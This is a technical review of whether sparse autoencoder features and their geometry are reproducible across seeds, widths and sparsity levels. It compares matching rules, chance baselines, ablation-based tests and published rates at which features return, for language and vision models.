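# Stability of sparse autoencoder feature geometry across random seeds and dictionary sizes

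## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what can differ between two runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called its dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, use SAEs to break that activity into parts that a person can name, such as one direction for French text and another for legal citations.

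Training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same activations do not produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs of about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were common to different seeds. That figure counts feature directions one at a time and does not measure how they are arranged. Some directions lie close together, some span a common plane, and some form groups. This arrangement could in principle be similar across runs even if most of the individual features differ, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

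### Activations as sums of directions

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and every layer revises the list. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, all layers read from and add to one running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel. In the small model Pythia-70m, the stream holds 512 numbers per token, so a token's activations at a given layer form a point in a 512-dimensional space.

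Single coordinates of that space usually don't correspond to single concepts. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and in the residual stream no operation treats any coordinate specially, so there is no reason to expect a concept to align with one. The linear representation hypothesis assigns concepts to directions instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $w_i$ is the direction of a concept and $x_i$ is how strongly it is present. Barez and colleagues see support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have their own direction, and list counterexamples to the strong version, in which all do. For instance, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional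 subspace. No single direction can represent the whole circle, so an SAE has to cover it with several directions, whose placement can vary somewhat.

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these extra directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. They trained a toy network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because reading off one concept also picks up a little of its neighbours,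 but this happens less often when concepts are rarely present, since they seldom occur together. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give every concept its own.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, a method that looks for such sums might recover the directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the SAE as two maps:

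$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder takes an activation $h$ with $d$ entries and returns a longer list $z$ with $F$ entries, most of which the function $\sigma$ sets to zero. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{dec}$ by its entry of $z$ and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. A feature is one of the $F$ hidden units, with its activation $z_i$ on each input and its decoder direction $e_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$. Training minimises

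$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus, in some variants, a penalty that keeps $z$ sparse. Most recipes hold every decoder direction at length one. Without that rule, as Barez and colleagues explain, an SAE could shrink the entries of $z$ and lengthen the columns to compensate, which lowers a penalty on size without making anything sparser.

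The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of the feature activations, which also pushes down the values of features that ought to be active.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input, zeroes the others and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, $k$ per input on average, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.
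- JumpReLU lets a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and training penalises the number of active features.

The loss measures reconstruction error and the sparsity of $z$, but no term in it ties a given direction to a given concept. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physical equations, states that infinitely many dictionaries can therefore meet the same reconstruction and sparsity objectives. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss being non-convex, with many local optima. Theorists call this problem non-identifiability. A dictionary is identifiable if training recovers the directions that generated the data, up to their order and scale. Classical results guarantee this when the true directions overlap little. When they overlap a lot, different sparse sums can give the same vector, and Barez and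 colleagues think high overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

### Seed, width and sparsity level

The seed sets the random starting weights. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so a new seed means a new random draw of 8,192 starting directions. They feed every run the same data in the same order, as do Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also selects the training samples. This difference is easy to overlook when comparing numbers across studies. Lim and colleagues suspect that a shared data order makes their runs easier to match, in which case fully independent runs would agree less.

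Some comparisons use runs that share some or all of their starting weights. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) re-examines archetypal SAEs, which confine decoder directions to a region spanned by the data and had a reputation for stability. Both runs in the original comparison began with the same dictionary, so their agreement at the end shows only that training preserved the common start. It does not show that runs with different starts converge, a stronger property that *Ablating Archetypes* calls stabilization. Public collections should also be checked for shared starts. Paulo and Belrose learned from the makers of Gemma Scope, a large open set of SAEs, that every SAE in it began from the same seed, and they suspect that earlier success in matching its features across layers depended on this.

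The researcher chooses the width $F$, so it reveals little about how many concepts a network holds. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million features for the model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were live. Changing the width also changes the feature directions. A narrow SAE tends to merge correlated concepts into one feature, and a wider one may replace a broad feature with several specific ones (feature splitting). Two dictionaries of different widths cannot match one to one. If one is twice as wide as the other, at least half of the wider dictionary's features have no partner of their own.

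The sparsity level is the number of features active on one input. Raising it improves the reconstruction. In TopK SAEs of 16,384 features on the language model GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured explained variance of 0.862 with 32 active features and 0.902 with 80. The sparsity level also affects which directions an SAE tends to learn. Representing a red car takes one active feature if the SAE has a single feature for "red car" and two if it has separate features for "red" and "car", so a low level favors combined features. Shi and colleagues report that features mix correlated concepts when the level is too low and mix concepts in a different, degenerate way when it is too high.

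A feature's number is arbitrary under all of these settings. Paulo and Belrose point out that reordering the rows of an SAE's encoder (and its biases), and the columns of its decoder to match, produces an SAE that computes exactly the same function with exactly the same features, though its weight matrices may look nothing like the originals. Feature 4,112 of one run therefore has no special relation to feature 4,112 of another, and any comparison has to begin by working out which features, if any, correspond.

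### The geometry of a dictionary

The cosine of two directions of length one is their dot product: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposed. The geometry of a dictionary is the table of cosines between its own decoder directions,

$$G_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j .$$

Shi and colleagues use the same table under its mathematical name, the Gram matrix. A dictionary of 8,192 features has about 33.5 million distinct pairs. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound which implies that the cosines between 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions have a root mean square of at least about 0.04, so they cannot all be zero. Two dictionaries of equal width have the same geometry if renumbering the features of one can make their tables equal.

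The table records how directions lie relative to one another but not where each one points, so rotating a whole dictionary leaves the table unchanged. Two dictionaries with the same table can differ only by a rotation, a reflection, or both.

Three features and activations with four coordinates are enough to illustrate what follows. The first two coordinates form the first plane, and the last two form the second. Dictionary A has three directions in the first plane, 120° apart, an arrangement also found in trained toy networks. The table compares A with three other dictionaries. Two features count as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, a commonly used threshold.

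| Dictionary | Its directions | Cosines between them | Features that match one of A's | Space they span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0°, 120°, 240° in the first plane | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | | first plane |
| B | 60°, 180°, 300° in the first plane | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 of 3 (best cosine 0.5) | first plane |
| C | 0°, 120°, 240° in the second plane | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 of 3 (best cosine 0) | second plane |
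| D | 0°, 120° in the first plane, and the third coordinate axis | −0.5, 0, 0 | 2 of 3 (cosine 1) | first plane and one more dimension |

Dictionaries A, B and C have identical geometry but share no features. C's features point in directions unrelated to A's and would be useless for activations that stay in the first plane, so training on those activations would be unlikely to produce C. B is more realistic. If the activations are spread evenly around the first plane, rotating the entire SAE by 60° doesn't change the loss, so whether training produces A or B depends only on the random initialization.

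Lim and colleagues did the same with real dictionaries, as a control for another experiment. They paired SAEs from different seeds of Pythia-70m and randomly rotated one SAE in each pair. The rotation left that SAE's internal cosines unchanged, but no matches at 0.7 remained between the two. Agreement between two cosine tables is therefore not enough to show that two runs found the same directions.

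Dictionary D shows the opposite mismatch. Two of its three directions are exactly A's, but two of the three cosines have changed, because a pair is certain to keep its cosine only if both members return. In a large dictionary, if 30% of features return and they are scattered at random, only about 9% of pairs return whole. Approximate matches preserve even less of the geometry. If a cosine of 0.7 counts as a match, a feature can move by about 45° between runs. Two perpendicular features could therefore each tilt 45° towards the other and still pass as matches, while the cosine between them went from 0 to 1. Matching features guarantee the same geometry only if every direction returns exactly.

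### Levels at which two runs can agree

Two runs agree on single directions when a feature in one has a partner in the other that points nearly the same way. They agree on pairwise relations when features that are close together in one run have counterparts that are close together in the other. They agree on a subspace when a set of features in one run spans the same plane or higher-dimensional subspace as a set in the other, even if the individual directions differ. A and B agree on a subspace, and Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many real features that fail to return behave like the features in A and B.

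A cluster is a coarser unit than a single feature. It is a group of features that lie close together or fire on related inputs, and it can recur across runs even if its membership changes. Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds but that broader semantic clusters "may remain more consistent". The claim about clusters is tentative, and they give no measurement of the clusters. A hierarchy relates a broad feature to narrower ones that are active on part of its inputs. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two features is the parent, and a test of hierarchies must also use activations.

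If a second run recovers every direction exactly, it also recovers the cosines and the subspaces. Otherwise, success at one level guarantees little at the others. For example, C reproduces all of A's pairwise relations but in a different subspace from A's. A report of "stable structure" is therefore ambiguous unless the study specifies which level it means.

The distinction matters in practice for anyone who maps features from one SAE. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal ideation in text, plots decoder directions in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together. It compares the maps of models trained on different datasets to see how added training data changes the organisation of risk-related features, and treats the maps as exploratory. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds would also give different maps,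 so a difference between datasets is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the difference between seeds.

Mapping features by their decoder directions sometimes reveals no structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), an atlas of features from two models of gene activity in single cells, tried UMAP on decoder directions and got shapeless clouds; the mean cosine between pairs was 0.0007. The atlas instead places features by how often they fire together. That layout depends on activations, so its reproducibility would have to be tested with a second seed, separately from that of the cosine table.

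## When two features from different dictionaries count as the same

Some rules for pairing features from two dictionaries compare decoder directions, and others compare the inputs on which the features fire. A recent test compares how removing each feature changes the network's output. The same pair can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Pairing features by direction

The simplest rule computes the cosine between the decoder direction of each feature in dictionary A and every decoder direction in dictionary B, and counts a match if the largest cosine reaches a threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7. They prefer this rule because it takes little compute and determines separately for each feature whether it has a match, which they need to estimate the feature's reappearance probability (the share of other runs that contain a match for it). The rule is many-to-one,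 so several features of A can match the same feature of B.

A one-to-one assignment rules such sharing out. It gives every feature $i$ of A its own partner $\pi(i)$ in B and picks, among all possible pairings, the one with the largest total

$$\sum_i e_i \cdot e'_{\pi(i)} .$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly, but its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

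The two rules part ways when two features compete for one partner. Here are invented cosines between three features of A and three of B:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Matching each feature of A to the feature of B with the highest cosine pairs both a1 and a2 with b1, and a3 with b3, so all three have a match at 0.7. Matching from B to A gives only two matches, because b2's highest cosine with any feature of A is 0.60. One-to-one assignment pairs a2 with b1, a1 with b2 and a3 with b3, for a total cosine of 2.35. Pairing a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 instead would lower the total to 2.15. Only two of the three assigned pairs reach 0.7, so a1 counts as unmatched even though its cosine with b1 is 0.95.

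When two trained dictionaries have equal width, two features in one seldom share a nearest counterpart in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues studied 96 GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features each and got nearly the same set of matched features when they replaced best cosine with Hungarian assignment. The overlap was 0.978, measured as the number of features matched under both rules divided by the number matched under at least one. Paulo and Belrose also found that most features in Pythia-160M SAEs had the same cosine under both rules. The exceptions were features whose nearest counterpart was assigned to another feature.

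Duplicates within a dictionary can make the choice of score matter more. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports two cross-seed scores, DCS and MCC, for SAEs on the vision model DINOv2. With about 32 active features per input, TopK SAEs had 3 duplicated features and scored 0.90 on DCS and 0.88 on MCC. MP-SAEs, a variant that selects its active features one after another, had 352 duplicates and scored 0.87 on DCS and 0.69 on MCC. MCC usually means an average over one-to-one pairs, which would explain why it fell so far. Once one copy is paired with the best match, the other copy has to be paired with a worse one. Feature splitting causes the same problem between dictionaries of different widths.

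All of this concerns the decoder, which determines what a feature adds to the reconstruction. The encoder determines when the feature fires, and the encoder and decoder directions can diverge during training even if they start out equal. Paulo and Belrose therefore compute separate assignments from the decoder and encoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. The average cosine was 0.72 where the two assignments agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that meets this stricter rule side by side, so the effect of the rule is visible.

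### Thresholds and averages

When two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 (an angle of about 46°), projecting one onto the other keeps 49% of its squared length. The other 51% is orthogonal to the second direction.

The evidence for a cutoff of 0.7 comes from the distribution of matched cosines, where Paulo and Belrose found two peaks, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. A cutoff between the peaks separates the two groups fairly well. In one example they selected to illustrate this, a pair with a cosine of 0.75, the automatic descriptions of both features concern percent signs. In another, at 0.44, one description concerns abbreviated place names in legal citations and the other only punctuation marks. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cutoff, the share of stable features fell and the share of unstable ones rose in every type of SAE they tried,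 but the ranking of the types did not change. Comparisons between SAE types at the same threshold are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Song and colleagues avoid the cutoff by averaging. For dictionaries with $F_A$ and $F_B$ features and $n = \min(F_A, F_B)$, their score is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |e_i \cdot e'_j| ,$$

where $M$ runs over all one-to-one pairings of $n$ features. TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached about 0.80 in their experiments. That average hides a good deal. Every pair might sit at 0.80, or three quarters of the features might return exactly while the rest find partners at 0.2. The absolute value is a further choice, and it treats opposite directions as the same feature. In an SAE whose activations cannot be negative, a feature that adds $e$ cannot do the work of one that adds $-e$, so there the score is too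 generous.

The score also depends on the $n$ in the formula. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data built from 80 known directions. The SAEs scored 0.95 when compared with the true directions but 0.77 when compared with each other. The first comparison uses only the 80 learned features that best match the true directions, whereas the second has to pair all 160. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to excess capacity, which lets several learned features represent the same true direction about equally well, so different runs learn different ones. Two runs can therefore have low agreement even if both have found all the true directions.

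### Pairing features by activation

Features from two SAEs trained on the same layer can also be compared by their activations on the same tokens. If $z_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$ and $z'_j(t)$ is that of feature $j$ in the other SAE, their activation correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two series over a large sample of tokens. Either best-partner or one-to-one matching can use it in place of the cosine. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, traces the idea to a 2016 study that paired single units of two networks by correlation.

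Correlation needs no common coordinate system, so it can compare features from different models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether different language models converge on similar features. The cosine between decoder directions from two different models is meaningless unless the two spaces are aligned first. But features can fire together without doing the same thing. If two concepts nearly always occur on the same tokens, their features correlate strongly even if their decoder directions differ.

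Optimal transport can match two features even if they don't fire on exactly the same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each feature as a distribution over the network's hidden states, using the tokens on which it fires most strongly and weighting each by its share of the total activation. Moving weight between hidden states carries a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and the distance between two features is the smallest total penalty for turning one distribution into the other. Suppose one feature puts 0.8 of its weight on state $x$ and 0.2 on state $y$, while another puts half on each. The smallest penalty comes from moving 0.3 from $x$ to $y$, so the distance is 0.3 times the penalty for moving one unit of weight between them. Each feature's match is the one at the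 smallest distance.

Cao and colleagues prove that a match computed from a finite sample is correct if the gap between the best and second-best candidates is more than twice the estimation error. They developed and tested the method for following features from layer to layer, where decoder directions belong to different spaces. They did not test it between seeds. By design, the distance does not depend on a feature's overall strength. If one feature fires on the same tokens as another at a tenth of the strength, the distance between them is zero, though removing one would have a very different effect from removing the other.

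### The cosine that chance produces

A best cosine is the largest of thousands of values, so it is well above zero even for unrelated dictionaries. How far above follows from a short calculation. Take a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine averages zero, its mean square is $1/d$, and for large $d$ it is close to normally distributed. The probability that it exceeds $t$ is then roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ random directions, the expected number that exceed $t$ is about $F e^{-dt^2/2}$, and the largest cosine lies near the value of $t$ at which this number drops to one:

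$$F e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}} .$$

For the GPT-2 dictionaries, with $F = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, this gives a best cosine of 0.16. The approximation is slightly high; a finer one gives about 0.14. Dimension affects the result much more than dictionary width does. Eight times as many features would raise the figure only to 0.18, while 16,384 random directions in 128 dimensions would produce a best cosine of about 0.39.

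Random directions in 768 dimensions almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7. By the same formula, the expected number of such chance matches for one feature is below $10^{-70}$. Random alignment therefore has practically no effect on counts of matches at that threshold, but it can raise average cosines, so an average must be compared with the level that unrelated dictionaries would reach, called the null.

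Two workshop papers from 2026 score SAEs this way. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives a more exact version of the null, which agrees with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then tracks SAEs as they train on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stops improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The average best cosine between seeds is still at the level of random dictionaries then, but it keeps rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73. That is 2.44 times the null, so the null is about 0.30. An average of 0.30 would therefore mean no agreement beyond chance here, but it would be about twice the chance level for the GPT-2 dictionaries.

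The delay can make an effect of short training look like an effect of width. On one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu varied the width from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations use. With enough training, reproducibility at every width ended between 4.3 and 4.7 times the null. With less training, it had seemed to break down at a certain ratio of width to effective rank.

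High agreement early in training can also be temporary. A common repair for features that never fire is to restart them in new directions. In the arithmetic model, this raised the average cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the average then fell below that of runs without the repair. Anyone who had stopped at epoch 10 would have reported excellent reproducibility, but Liu calls the spike an artifact of training dynamics.

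*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar result for short training runs on stored activations, where decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the null even though reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but measures based on activations and on function lagged behind. The paper also treats scores from different pairs of runs as dependent. Five seeds give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten scores contain less information than ten independent experiments would.

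A random dictionary is still a weak baseline. Network activations vary far more along some directions than others, and two SAEs that only followed this shared spread would already agree more than random directions do. If all 16,384 directions were confined to the same 100 dimensions, the formula would give a chance level of 0.44. A stricter control is to train SAEs on data that match the activations only in this spread. Li included such a control in the most direct test so far of whether matched features do the same thing.

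### Removing a feature and then its match

Li worked with two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each cuts an image into patches and holds one vector per patch at every layer, so a patch plays the role that a token plays in a language model. To remove a feature, Li subtracts its contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) from every vector at one layer and runs the remaining layers as usual. The effect of the removal is the resulting change $\delta$ in the encoder's final output. Li then restores the original activations, removes the feature's one-to-one match from an SAE trained with another seed, and records the change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two:

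$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with both sums taken over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. A match with an effect in the right direction at half the strength would just pass.

Li fixed this bound in advance, after developing the test on a separate setting that is excluded from the main results. Each of the three main settings has five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained from different seeds on 4,000 photographs. From each SAE, Li sampled 128 features and paired each one with its match in each of the other four SAEs, which makes 2,560 pairs per setting. Li scored the pairs on 500 photographs that no SAE had trained on.

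| Setting | Width | Active features per patch | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

The choice of 0.25 as the bound does not affect the ordering of the settings. At a stricter bound of 0.1 the shares are 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and at 0.5 they are 16%, 46% and 75%. On 500 fresh images, the number of passing pairs changed by at most 12 in any setting. It is harder to explain why the settings differ so much, because the two DINOv2 rows differ in layer, width and number of active features all at once.

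The controls leave little room for accidental passes:

- Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values and matched features into them. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.
- Other SAEs trained on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. None of 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP, and one passed for DINOv2 at layer 11. Li did not run this control at layer 6.
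- Within the real SAEs, Li shuffled the matches so that each feature received another feature's partner. None of 4,608 pairs passed.

The Gaussian control resolves the concern about shared spread, at least in the two settings where Li ran it. The random-decoder control is harder to interpret because its SAEs reconstruct worse and have about two to five times as many active features as the trained ones.

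Its 0% contrasts with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which found that SAEs with random or largely frozen parts score about as well as fully trained ones on common benchmarks: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The two results are compatible because a random dictionary may contain directions that are useful for editing a model without containing any that reproduce the effect of one particular learned feature. Such benchmark scores therefore cannot show whether two runs found the same features.

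In Li's three settings, every pair that passed had a decoder cosine and an encoder cosine above the usual threshold of 0.7. Of the pairs that met this condition, 59% passed at DINOv2 layer 6, 79% in SigLIP and 89% at DINOv2 layer 11, so the threshold also accepts many pairs that fail.

A pair might fail because the second SAE has split the feature into several. Li tested this by building substitutes from up to eight features, and also by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features. Even with the weighted sum, few of the pairs with a cosine at or below 0.7 passed: 2 of 2,048, 4 of 1,222 and 11 of 544. For the great majority of these features, the second SAE contains no fixed combination of features whose removal has the same effect.

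### Why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough

The same comparison at the edited layer itself, before any later layer has run, has a simple formula. On a given patch the first feature contributes $z\,e$ and its match contributes $z'e'$. Both directions have length one, so the squared difference is $z^2 + z'^2 - 2zz'(e \cdot e')$. Summing over all patches and dividing by $\sum z^2$ gives what Li calls the layer error,

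$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the size of the match's list divided by the size of the first feature's. The quantity $\rho$ is close to the activation correlation for features that rarely fire. Li predicts that a pair will pass the output test if its layer error is at most 0.25.

For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. To get down to 0.25, a pair needs $c\rho \ge \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$. A few cases show how demanding that is:

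| Decoder cosine $c$ | Activation cosine $\rho$ | Layer error at equal strength ($r = 1$) | Lowest possible layer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fail the layer rule even if they fire on the same patches in perfect proportion, because their error is at least 0.51, twice the bound. To pass with such activations, their directions must be within 30° of each other, whereas the usual threshold allows 46°. In the last row, a pair with identical directions fails by the same margin because its activations agree only at 0.7.

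Li fitted the pair of cosine thresholds that best predicts the output test and got 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. Of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, this cosine rule misclassified 57 to 86 and the layer rule 23 to 34. Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, but it also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on fresh images and on a second sample of features. On the fresh images, a threshold on $\rho$ alone made 41, 57 and 45 errors in the three settings, while the cosine rule made 65, 56 and 81. So once one-to-one assignment has paired two features, whether they fire together predicts the test result about as well as their encoder and decoder directions do in one setting, and better in the other two.

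The layer rule takes about a hundredth of a second per pair at DINOv2 layer 6, while running the later layers takes more than a second. The rule is a good screen but not a full replacement for running those layers. On a third, independent set of images, one pair's layer error stayed low at 0.178, but its output error was 0.451 because the later layers had enlarged a small difference between the two features.

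### What a cosine match establishes

In a space of several hundred dimensions, a decoder cosine above 0.7 is too high to be chance, so it shows that two runs learned related directions. It does not show when the features fire. Li made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoder rows between features. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, yet none of the 640 pairs in a setting passed the output test.

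A match between two features does not establish that they share a meaning. Paulo and Belrose report that their close pairs tend to fire in similar contexts and receive similar descriptions. Li tried to check this for images by labeling each feature with the type of object it mostly fires on, but more than 90% of the sampled features fit no object category, which left too few to compare.

Agreement between seeds also does not show that the network uses the direction. The two SAEs share an architecture, training objective and data, and any of these could lead both to the same direction. Song and colleagues recommend reporting consistency when researchers develop, benchmark or share SAEs, but warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still support explanations of the model that are plausible but wrong.

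## How many single features return under another seed

The rate at which single features return under another seed is the baseline for any claim about geometry, because a recurring neighbourhood or cluster is informative only if it recurs more often than the return rates of its individual features would predict. Published rates range from under 4% to over 90%, depending on the matching rule, the network, and the SAE's type, width and training time.

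### Agreement between two runs and among nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a transformer layer) of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Under their strict rule, which compares both encoders and decoders, SAEs trained with two different seeds shared 42% of their features. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B uses the same rule, but for SAEs four times as wide.

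They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in one SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of having a partner in each of the other runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would have none. So some features recur in many runs, while others almost never do. The share of features without any partner fell slowly with more seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero. This extrapolates from nine runs, but it suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained.

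### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the reliability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs from different seeds on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and a training budget of a billion tokens. One SAE serves as the anchor. For each of its features $i$, they count how many of the other $N = 95$ SAEs contain a match:

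$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\; e_i^{(0)} \cdot e_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7\Big\} .$$

The superscript indexes the SAE, with 0 for the anchor, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A feature with a match in 57 of the 95 SAEs has an estimated reappearance probability of 0.6. With 95 comparisons, the standard error is at most about 0.05. A feature is stable if $\hat{p}_i \ge 0.95$ (a match in at least 91 SAEs) and unstable if $\hat{p}_i \le 0.05$ (a match in at most 4).

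The mean probability that a feature returns under another seed is about 0.75. The distribution has two steep peaks, a large one near 1 and a small one near 0. Among features with a reasonably accurate automatic description, 6,547 had a probability of at least 0.95 and 1,053 were between 0.90 and 0.95, while 1,020 were below 0.05 and 220 were between 0.05 and 0.10. However, in the paper's comparison of SAE types, 52.2% of the features in this setting are stable, 9.8% are unstable, and the other 38% are in between. Those 38% must average a little over 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75.

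The mean is also the share of features that a typical second run would match, so it is the number to compare with 42% and 30%. The studies differ in model, part of the layer used, width and matching rule (Gerasimov and colleagues do not require the encoders to agree), so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these.

How well a neighbourhood should survive a change of seed depends on which features it contains, so for geometry the distribution of the features' chances of returning matters as much as the mean. If features return independently, a feature and its ten nearest neighbours all return with probability $0.75^{11}$, about 4%, when each has the average chance, but with probability at least 57% when all eleven are stable.

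### SAE type and sparsity level

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for five types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer at the same width. One type, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
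| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

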